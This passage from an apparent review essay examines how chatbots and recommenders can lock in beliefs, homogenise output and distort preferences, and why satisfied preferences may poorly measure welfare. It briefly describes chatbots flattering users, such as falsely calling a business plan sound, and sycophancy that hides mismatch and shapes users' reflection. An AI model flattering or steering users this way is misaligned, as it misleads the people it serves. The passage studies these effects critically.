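| Assistant's pull (a) | Lag behind steady change | Time to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
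| 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 steps |

With a pull of 0.1, raising the update rate u from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated whole populations. After an extreme shock, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum. They kept using their assistants heavily because use in this model depends on how well the assistant matches the person, not on how well either fits the environment. The researchers call this a trust trap. Sycophancy makes it harder to escape because it hides the mismatch that would otherwise lead people to use the assistant less.

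Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but the equations imply a delay rather than a permanent trap. If the environment stops changing, the person always catches up eventually. The delay matters most when the environment changes again before the person has caught up.

The model also assumes that people do better the more closely they match prevailing norms. By that measure, someone who resists a cruel new norm is maladapted, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. The assistant's pull is also an assumption. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which measured how false beliefs develop in conversations between people and chatbots, provides some evidence for such a pull. The chatbot's influence on the person remained detectable about twice as long as the person's influence on the chatbot. But the study measured beliefs within a conversation,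 not values over months.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) gives the most developed account of lock-in for a population. They propose that people and chatbots can lock each other into false beliefs by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman thinks a new bridge will open in May and tells a chatbot so. The company trains the next version on her messages and other people's. She asks that version when the bridge will open, and it answers May. This makes her more confident, although the answer is partly based on her own guess. The company then trains on her more confident messages.

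The formal model has N agents, namely one chatbot and N−1 people, all trying to estimate a fixed number μ. At every step each of them makes a noisy measurement of it. Each agent has a private estimate, μ̂, which is the average of its own measurements, and an aggregate belief, ν̂, which also includes what others report. Confidence is measured as precision, the reciprocal of the variance. The precision p of a private estimate grows by the same amount with each measurement. The precision q of an aggregate belief follows these rules:

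person's new q = own p + b × chatbot's previous q

chatbot's new q = own p + c × sum of all the people's previous q.

The trust weight b is how much each person trusts the chatbot. The weight c is how much the chatbot trusts each person, and it represents how strongly the chatbot learns from users. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The aggregate belief is an average of the estimates, weighted in the same way.

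The mistake is that nobody subtracts what they themselves contributed. If every person's precision rises by one unit, the chatbot's rises by (N−1)c at the next step. The step after that, each person gets back (N−1)bc units. The recycled confidence therefore grows without limit if

(N − 1) × b × c > 1.

Above this threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows only linearly, so early errors outweigh everything learned later. At or below the threshold, beliefs converge on the truth.

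With N = 101 and both trust weights at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is at the threshold but not above it, so the group still converges on the truth, though it becomes overconfident. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the recycled confidence grows by 21% every two steps. After 100 steps it has grown about 14,000-fold, while each person's own evidence is only 100 times what it was after the first step.

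Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because a weight of 0.1 already discounts the other's confidence tenfold. But they note that it doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, since people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the chatbot divides a total weight of 1 among all its users, then c = 1/(N−1) and the condition becomes b > 1 however many users there are, so people would have to trust the chatbot's belief more than their own. The condition may therefore be easy or hard to meet, depending on how trust changes with the size of the group.

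### What the theorem proves

Above the threshold, the aggregate belief ν̂ has zero probability of converging on the truth. The printed theorem has the private estimate μ̂ in place of ν̂, which must be a slip, because a private estimate is an average of independent measurements and converges on the truth regardless of what anyone trusts. The proof in the appendix defines the error using ν̂.

"False" here means only that the aggregate belief will not settle exactly on μ; the theorem does not give the size of the error. Above the threshold, later measurements count for less and less. With both weights at 0.11, each measurement counts about 9% less than the one before it, so the group's final belief depends mostly on each agent's first few dozen measurements. Since 101 agents contribute, the final error is typically only about 3% of the error in a single measurement. If one thermometer reading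 is typically off by a degree, the group would be off by about 0.03 degrees.

The greater danger is that the group can no longer learn. If the temperature changed, the group would keep reporting the old one with complete confidence. This harm doesn't arise in the model because μ never changes.

People's preferences change and differ from person to person. There is no single correct answer to how much everyone should like jazz, so a population can't double-count evidence about it in the model's sense. Something similar might happen when people judge what is worth wanting by what others seem to want, such as when they decide whether to have children. But modeling that would require a replacement for the true value of μ, and this model doesn't include one.

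Double counting is avoidable in principle. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to tell new observations from repeated reports of old ones. With ordinary training, eight repeats of existing evidence shifted one model's answer by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 50% into about 73%. With the new method, the shift was only enough to turn 50% into 52%. The models still responded to new evidence about as accurately as before. However, the prompts stated where each report came from, and the users were simulated. A company training on ordinary conversations would first have to work out which of its users' opinions had come from its own chatbot.

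### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words instead of numbers. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 agents with opinions on a contested question and an "authority" they consulted. The agents treated the authority as an expert, but it got its views from theirs. The four topics came from a Reddit debate forum and included whether population decline is good for young people and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. Another model rated each agent's belief from 0 to 1.

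Opinions became less varied on all four topics, and the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were close to 0.9. Eight runs gave similar results.

The instructions may explain much of this. When updating their beliefs, the agents had to "take a unambiguous stance" and could not call the issue complex, which makes extreme outcomes more likely. Their prompts also said that the authority had expertise and told them how much to trust it. The simulation shows that agents who defer to a summary of their own opinions can come to agree. It doesn't show that the agreement is hard to reverse, because the agents never received new evidence about the topics that might have changed their minds.

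Real people may also converge less than copies of one model do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which networks of AI agents lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance of diversity and creativity. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes another simulation, in which a language model had more influence on collective opinion when group members were alike.

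### The WildChat study

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analyzing WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI models over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then used language models to extract the concepts people mentioned or implied, such as "climate change". They arranged the concepts in a tree, with general ones near the root and specific ones at the tips. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

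Their main measure of diversity takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. Closely related concepts share a small branch. The score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair had 100 concepts.

The researchers tested whether diversity fell over time, and whether its trend turned downwards when OpenAI replaced older model versions with updated ones. They assumed that each updated version was trained on more recent human data.

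| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend in value-laden diversity, GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Trend in value-laden diversity, GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Change of trend at three version updates, main measure | Downwards each time |
| Effect of updates on the same users, six measures | Negative on all six, significant on two |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users contradicts a simple version of the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but say this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-laden concepts. The version updates give the hypothesis more support, though four of the six measures showed no significant change for the most recent GPT-3.5 update.

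The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to guarantee. If an update coincided with the end of a school term, essay questions about religion and politics would disappear for reasons unrelated to training. An update also changes a model's style, abilities and refusals, any of which could affect what people ask. Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as early evidence and say they are unsure why diversity dropped.

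The mix of users could change too. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. The average conversation changed considerably, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Individual users changed very little. They also found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones, so WildChat is a poor guide to the general population.

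Tests that follow the same people over time are therefore the most relevant to lock-in, but they provide the weakest evidence. Qiu and colleagues ran six of these tests on the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other factors. The effect on the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07). Two other effects were significant, with p-values of about 0.03, but this is weak support because neither would pass the usual strict correction for running six tests. All six effects are in the same direction, which is not very surprising because the measures overlap.

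Other studies of individuals differ on the direction of change. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, Copilot users began using the chatbot for 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject, while less active WildChat users branched out. Even a clear fall in diversity would be hard to interpret, because someone may stop asking a chatbot about religion after finding a better person to ask, without any change in their faith. A fall would show lock-in only if diversity failed to recover when people switched to another system or stopped using chatbots.

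### Homogenised output

People's work can also become more similar even if their tastes don't. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who weigh how closely an AI's output matches their taste against the effort of explaining that taste.

Suppose three people each need a wedding speech, and a chatbot writes five-minute speeches by default. The first wants six minutes but accepts the default because it is close enough. The second wants nine minutes, so she writes a longer prompt and settles for eight. The third wants a twenty-minute speech in verse and writes it himself. The first two speeches are closer to the default than they would have been without the chatbot. Castro and colleagues prove that, in their model, AI-assisted output is always less distinctive than what the same person would have made alone. People whose tastes fall between the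 most common and the rarest lose the most individuality, because those with common tastes give up little and those with the rarest tastes avoid the AI.

If developers train the next model on these outputs, it is fitted to a narrower range of tastes than people actually have. Users find it harder to steer the new model towards an unusual result, so more of them accept the default, and the next round of training data is even more uniform. Castro and colleagues call this a "homogenization death spiral".

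Users can slow homogenisation. Some explain themselves at greater length when the default gets worse for them, and others stop using the AI, which puts more varied work back into the training data. In some versions of the model, homogenisation grows until people react, then eases and builds up again. Making it easier for people to explain their tastes also helps. Those tastes never change in the model, so the sameness comes from the effort of expressing them, not from people coming to want the default. It would be closer to lock-in if people forgot how to write their own speeches, or came to think that a speech ought to sound like the chatbot's.

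According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), controlled studies have found that AI assistance makes people's output more alike, but nobody has studied the full loop, in which AI systems are trained on output they helped produce. Developers could at least estimate the initial risk by sampling a model's ideas before release to predict how much its users' ideas will overlap, as *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) proposes.

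A greater variety of models might also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found, in experiments where AI models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text, that a diverse group of models performed better in the long run, while relying on a single kind of model sped up the decline in performance. But having everyone use the same algorithm isn't necessarily worse overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals mainly with hiring, casts doubt on the claim that it makes systematic exclusion more likely, and notes that it could reduce bias and make decisions more consistent.

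Choices that start out the same don't have to stay the same. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models make the choices, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to them. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day. How long they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part.

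## Why satisfied preferences can be a poor measure of welfare

Whether it matters that a system shapes, narrows or locks in someone's preferences depends partly on how preferences relate to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Companies that train on user feedback seldom state a view on this, but a short argument would justify what they do:

1. People's choices and ratings reveal what they prefer.
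2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. So a system that earns more positive feedback makes its users better off.

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes a version of this argument as the dominant account of what recommenders are for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar "preferentist" approach in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Both premises are open to doubt, because people sometimes choose things they do not want, and getting what they want does not always benefit them.

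### Impulsive choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved the crisps, or he may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, he would probably have welcomed a refill.

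Their model applies this to a person scrolling through a feed. The person's "system 2" looks ahead and knows what it wants, while their "system 1" reacts to whatever is on the screen. While system 2 is still interested, each item gives it an average value v, but it forgoes W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of triggering system 1, which makes the person move on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".

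System 2 wants to be there for the first 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps the person scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Therefore

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected value is negative, the person foresees this using system 2 and never opens the app. The table shows what happens as a feed becomes more moreish, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

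| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

The platform measures only how long sessions last. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the feed's moreishness (how much it makes users want to keep going) changes, sessions are longest exactly where the feed is worth nothing to the user. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey", and the engineers, who have watched engagement climb for months, can't tell why from session lengths alone.

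Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose nothing in the feed were moreish, and better material raised q until the average session reached 15 items. The user would then gain 7.5, whereas a session of that length was worth nothing in the table. Moreishness isn't always bad either, since a gripping video may also be more worth watching. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 of moreishness, the value to the user climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest.

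The model assumes that system 2's preferences define the user's welfare, and that the feed never changes what either system wants. It also assumes that system 2 correctly predicts its own gains, so nobody in the model uses an app that leaves them worse off overall. A defender of behavioural data could therefore propose measuring welfare by whether people use an app at all, rather than by how long they stay.

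Standard models of choice in machine learning do allow for mistakes, but only random ones. In the most common model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the option),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula that turns comparisons of chatbot replies into scores. If a man picks crisps over salad 73% of the time and β is 1, the model infers that crisps are worth one unit more to him. Random slips would average out over many choices, but a craving pushes the same way each time, so the model counts it as a preference.

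### Products that users would rather did not exist

The number of visits is also a poor measure of welfare when one person's use affects another's. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). With real money at stake, they asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the student's own.

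| Active users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave if the other participants were leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off without the platform | 60% | 46% |

The first row compares using TikTok with being the only one without it. Economists would usually read this as the benefit that users get, but TikTok's overall effect on welfare depends on a comparison with a campus that has no TikTok. Taken at face value, the averages imply that a user is $24 worse off than on such a campus, but would be $79 worse off if she were the only person to leave. She stays because leaving would make her another $55 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can affect people who are perfectly rational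 and have no trouble with self-control. When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the average amount students would pay to be rid of TikTok rises to $43 when non-users are included. In a similar experiment, students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so they did not feel this way about technology in general.

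The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at about 45%. Some may therefore have answered carelessly, although those who thought it more likely had an even stronger wish to be rid of the platform. The students may also have wrongly predicted how they would feel. Of Instagram's users, 54% did not think they would be better off without it, so the trap is common but far from universal.

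The finding means that a company that trains on return visits can see retention rise because staying away has become more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without iPhones. Teenagers may buy iPhones because they dread the stigma. A recommender could have a similar effect if it learned to promote whatever everyone at school will be discussing the next day.

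This is all consistent with the idea that satisfying preferences makes people better off, since the students' wish for a campus without TikTok is also a preference. But their daily use of the app could not reveal that preference, because a choice shows only what someone prefers among the options they have, and no student acting alone can choose a campus without TikTok.

### Posts that people engage with but do not value

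Users' behaviour in a feed can match their stated preferences on some subjects and diverge from them on others. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

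Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The political tweets it chose also expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

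The small overall preference for the algorithm matters as much as the political result, because it suggests that engagement was a tolerable guide to most of what people wanted. Stated preferences also have faults. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The reordering drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, so it may have had few civil posts from opponents to promote.

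*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared how 715 American users of X ranked 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

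Posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values. Those they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Only 6.8% of recorded engagements were replies, but Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply would then count as strong evidence that the user wants more posts like the one that provoked it. Their records of personal engagement come from only 149 people, and they have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch. If replies do cause it, X could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight, while still using behavioural data.

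### What it takes to satisfy a preference

Even if engineers knew exactly what every user preferred, they would still need the second premise, that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Philosophers use "satisfied" in a strict sense. According to *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a preference is satisfied if and only if what the person prefers is the case. The person need not know about it or feel anything.

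Suppose a woman wants her business plan to be sound. If a chatbot wrongly tells her that it is, she may be delighted and press thumbs-up, but she hasn't got what she wanted. Feedback like this measures how satisfied she feels, which doesn't count as welfare under a preference theory, so a company can't use that theory to defend flattery.

Satisfying a preference can also do harm. Suppose a hiker wants to drink from a stream, unaware that a dead sheep is lying in the water further up. He drinks and falls ill. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) notes that critics of preference satisfaction cite misinformed preferences like the hiker's, as well as preferences that people have adapted to constrained circumstances. Learning about the sheep would be enough to correct the hiker's preference, but adapted preferences are harder to correct.

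### The fox and the grapes

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the available options, so that the person no longer wants what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such preferences in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster criticizes utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the most welfare, when it measures welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

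The fox is mistaken about the grapes, and one bite would correct him. The more difficult case is a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them, because he has no false belief to correct.

A satisfaction score can make a loss of preferences look like progress. Suppose a streaming service's customers want ten kinds of programme and get six of them, so the service satisfies 60% of their wants. Adding two of the missing kinds would raise this to 80%. If the customers instead stopped wanting three of the four missing kinds, the service would satisfy six of their seven remaining wants, or 86%, without adding anything.

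Elster objects to only some changes of desire that suit a person's circumstances. He distinguishes adaptation, which happens without the person's awareness and is driven by the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, from character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want, as the Stoics advised. A runner with a ruined knee who joins a swimming club and works at learning to love the water is planning his character, whereas one who finds himself telling friends that running was always tedious has adapted. Elster thought character planning tends to raise people's opinion of what they can have, while adaptation tends to lower their opinion of what they can't.

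A person who asks a recommender to get them interested in mathematics is deliberately changing their own preferences. If a feed instead stopped showing someone mathematics two years ago and they no longer miss it, their preferences have probably adapted to what the feed offers. Both people may be content with what they see, and a satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Deprivation

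The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the same objection about poverty and oppression. People with very few prospects may cope by wanting little, so a measure based on unmet desires understates how badly off they are. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men, had no chance of promotion, and seemed to see little point in wanting anything different. By that measure, she might count as better off than a well-paid manager who has just missed a promotion. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics.

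The same problem could mislead a company about which users to help. Suppose a chatbot works well in English and badly in Nepali. English speakers have come to expect a lot and give it three stars out of five, while Nepali speakers, who have rarely had software that worked in their language, give it four. A company that puts its effort where ratings are lowest would improve the English version.

### Reasonable adaptation

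Nearly everyone has adapted to something, so adaptation can't be a defect in itself. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them on reflection. A man who gave up on professional football at seventeen may now love coaching the under-tens. If he thinks it over and is glad to have that preference, there seems little reason to discount it because of how it began. But a person's appraisal may have adapted along with the preference, which weakens the test. If Jayamma had endorsed her low expectations, few people would take that as proof that her pay was fair.

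The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders often think people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances when they haven't. A wife may defer to her husband about money so that she can have her way about their daughter's schooling. She may badly want a better arrangement but see no chance of getting one. Her behaviour then reflects her options, not a change in her desires, so the first premise, that choices reveal preferences, fails in her case. Khader still thinks some preferences are adaptive in a troubling way: they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. She wants anyone who hopes to help to identify these preferences together with the people who hold them.

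Her warning also applies to feeds. A father who plays the same forty minutes of rain sounds every night may still like music as much as he did before, and may be playing the sounds to help his baby sleep.

### Idealised preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist, thought that preferences could still serve as the measure of welfare if one corrected them first. His essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* appeared in the same volume as Elster's *Sour grapes*. Harsanyi separates manifest preferences, which show in people's behaviour, from true preferences, which people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. He also leaves out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from malice or envy. Philosophers call this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. (The "preference laundering" described earlier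 is something else: there, a system creates the wishes it appears to serve.)

This works well for the hiker, who would not want the water if he knew about the sheep, and for the guest with the crisps, who in a calmer moment would want fewer. It does nothing for the fox who knows the grapes are sweet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point: informed preferences are a sensible target when people change through learning, but when preferences drift or adapt, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones. (How a system should choose between earlier and later preferences is a separate problem.)

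The correction faces a further difficulty if the system also shapes the information and reflection it relies on. Suppose a company wants to know what its users would prefer on careful reflection, and many of them reflect with the help of its chatbot. If a woman asks it for help deciding whether to leave her job, the chatbot affects which facts she considers, in what order, and which questions she asks herself. Even if everything it tells her is true, a different selection of truths could lead her to a different decision. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right than those whose chatbot took the other side. If a company treated such conclusions as considered preferences, it would be evaluating its chatbot against preferences the chatbot had helped to form.

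Harsanyi's definition still holds, because it refers to full information and good reasoning, regardless of what the company provides. But nobody can observe a person's ideal preferences. The closest observable substitute is what people want after reflection, which the system may have influenced. A company could improve its measurement by asking people to reflect for a while without its product, using sources it did not choose, and checking whether they still want the same things.

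The influence may also be good. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can both help and hinder people in being their authentic selves, on an account of authenticity centred on self-understanding. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to the philosopher Queloz's worry that someone could use personal AI advisers to "manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power". Lang argues that his design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties, but a company that earns more when its users stay longer may well not honour it.

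### The paternalism objection

If someone other than the user decides which preferences count, that person may end up deciding how the user should live. The economist Robert Sugden raises this objection to other economists who try to correct for people's errors. He argues that they assume each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychology gives no good reason to think this agent exists. An expert who claims to serve people's true preferences may therefore be serving the expert's own. Sugden would protect people's opportunity to get what they choose, even if their choices are inconsistent.

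Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to this criticism because it treats system 2 as the real person without justification. A woman who plans to be asleep by eleven but is still watching clips at half past twelve may, on some nights, be enjoying herself, and her plan may have been too strict.

Sugden's objection is strong against a company that quietly overrides its users for their own good, but it does little to defend ranking by engagement. A feed has to put something first, and ranking by watch time gives more weight to impulses than a survey would. Sugden would probably accept letting people set their own rules, such as no autoplay after eleven, because this adds to their choices.

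The TikTok trap is a harder case for him, because each student already has every opportunity that one person can have. Banning the app on campus would please the 60% of users who would be better off without it but override the preferences of the rest. Bursztyn and colleagues discuss several policies in their 2026 summary, including voluntary schemes that would let people who want to leave do so together.

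Recommenders could also interfere less. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which deals with suggestions of where to go and how to get there, proposes that when it is doubtful that a suggestion would leave the user better off, the system should either let them choose unaided or offer options that are less likely to disappoint. This rule is modest and attractive, but applying it still requires estimating how much the user would benefit.

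### Recommenders without a theory of welfare

Khosrowi and Beck criticise research on recommender systems for largely ignoring this debate. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that researchers instead refer vaguely to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since overturned. Researchers therefore can't show that their data concern the preferences that matter to anyone's welfare. Khosrowi and Beck call for an interdisciplinary research programme to develop such an account.

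This criticism applies to the justification researchers give. A recommender can help people without a good theory behind it, just as cooks fed people before anyone understood vitamins. But the theory matters when measurements conflict. If watch time rises by 3% while survey scores fall by 2%, an engineer has to decide which to believe. "We give people what they prefer" doesn't help, because both numbers are meant to measure what people prefer.

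*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues that machine learning should borrow from welfare economics, which studies how to allocate limited resources for the greatest social benefit. It notes that more accurate predictions do not automatically produce better outcomes for society. The proposal would require designers to state whose benefit they are maximising, but it would not settle what counts as benefit, since economists have often measured that by preferences too.

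### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems in general. They point out that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. Two users may both prefer short answers, one because she is in a hurry and the other because he finds long ones evasive. A system that has learned only the ranking will give both a short answer about a cancer diagnosis, even though the first user might want all the detail she can get.

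Some options are also hard to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equal, which a single numerical score cannot represent. Such preferences may be common. Li cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

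Letting the score depend on the task helps, but if training adds up a system's scores across many tasks, this also gives the system a new incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They argue that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, and inform people facing hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It would respect the values behind a request, let those values change without manipulating them, and take other people into account.

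Some current training already resembles this. When a company asks raters which of two replies is more helpful or more truthful, the raters apply a standard, regardless of which reply they would enjoy more. Meta's expert annotators did something like this when comparing replies for helpfulness, but the users who left hearts did not. So the argument counts more against training on users' reactions than against training on human judgement in general.

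Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, but adaptation could distort the negotiation too, since people who have learned to expect little may settle for a poor standard. The ideal of a good assistant is also vague enough that two companies could endorse it and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell a lonely user to ring a friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are offering a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Preferences still matter under their proposal, because an assistant has to find out what each user wants.

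### Preferences as evidence

The best defence of preference measures is that preferences are evidence of what is good for people, even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. Most people know far more about their own lives than any company does, and they have to live with the results. Paying attention to what they choose also protects them from engineers and officials who think they know better. On this view, preferences are bad evidence in the cases of the fox and the crisps, but that is no reason to ignore preferences altogether.

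Feedback is most reliable when people can check what they got, know what else was available, choose calmly, and are not using the product only because everyone else does. A programmer who keeps an edit after running the code and a driver who rates a map app on arrival both meet most of these conditions, but someone who gives a companion chatbot a heart at two in the morning may meet none.

Finding out where feedback is a poor measure of welfare requires evidence other than the feedback itself, such as whether users sleep worse, regret the time they spent, or would pay to be rid of the product.

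## What a lost option is and what it is worth

A lost option is something a person could once have chosen, or come to choose, and now cannot, whether or not they miss it. So people can be content with what a system offers and still have lost options. Much of the value of a lost option comes from the chance that the person would have wanted it later.

### How options disappear

Suppose a woman who grew up speaking Polish reads Polish novels on an e-reader. This option could disappear in several ways.

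| What happens | Example | What would restore the option |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The shop withdraws its Polish books | The shop restocks them |
| Hidden | The shop never shows them to her, and she assumes it has none | A search, or a friend's remark |
| Made costly | They move to a separate subscription | A lower price or more money |
| No longer wanted | She has got used to thrillers and finds Polish novels slow | A change of taste |
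| Beyond her skill | Her Polish has become too rusty for a novel | Months of practice |

Hiding an option and making it costly are matters of degree. An extra £2 a month would hardly stop her, but £200 would.

An option that a person no longer wants is the hardest kind to classify. A reader who loses her taste for Polish novels still has the option of reading them, because she could open one tomorrow if she felt like it. She loses the option only if she can no longer come to want it, for example because her new taste has become fixed. She may also seem not to want the novels only because she can't get them, like the fox in Aesop's fable who calls the grapes he can't reach sour.

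An option can also be on offer to someone who has no means of using it. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) compares two people who own identical bicycles, one of whom has a disability that prevents riding. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) likewise distinguishes between having several valuable goals to choose from and being able to achieve the one you choose.

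One loss can lead to another. If the shop stops showing the woman Polish novels, she may read fewer of them and lose her fluency. Once enough customers read less Polish fiction, sales fall and the shop withdraws the books. A single search would have restored the option at the start, but by the end she would have to find another supplier and regain her fluency.

A person's final choice may not show whether they lost an option or had their preferences reshaped. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher. She may have chosen teaching freely, her society may have ruled out civil engineering, which she preferred, as unsuitable for women, or a village chief may have pressed her into wanting to teach. A record of her job would be the same in all three cases.

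### Flexibility when tastes are uncertain

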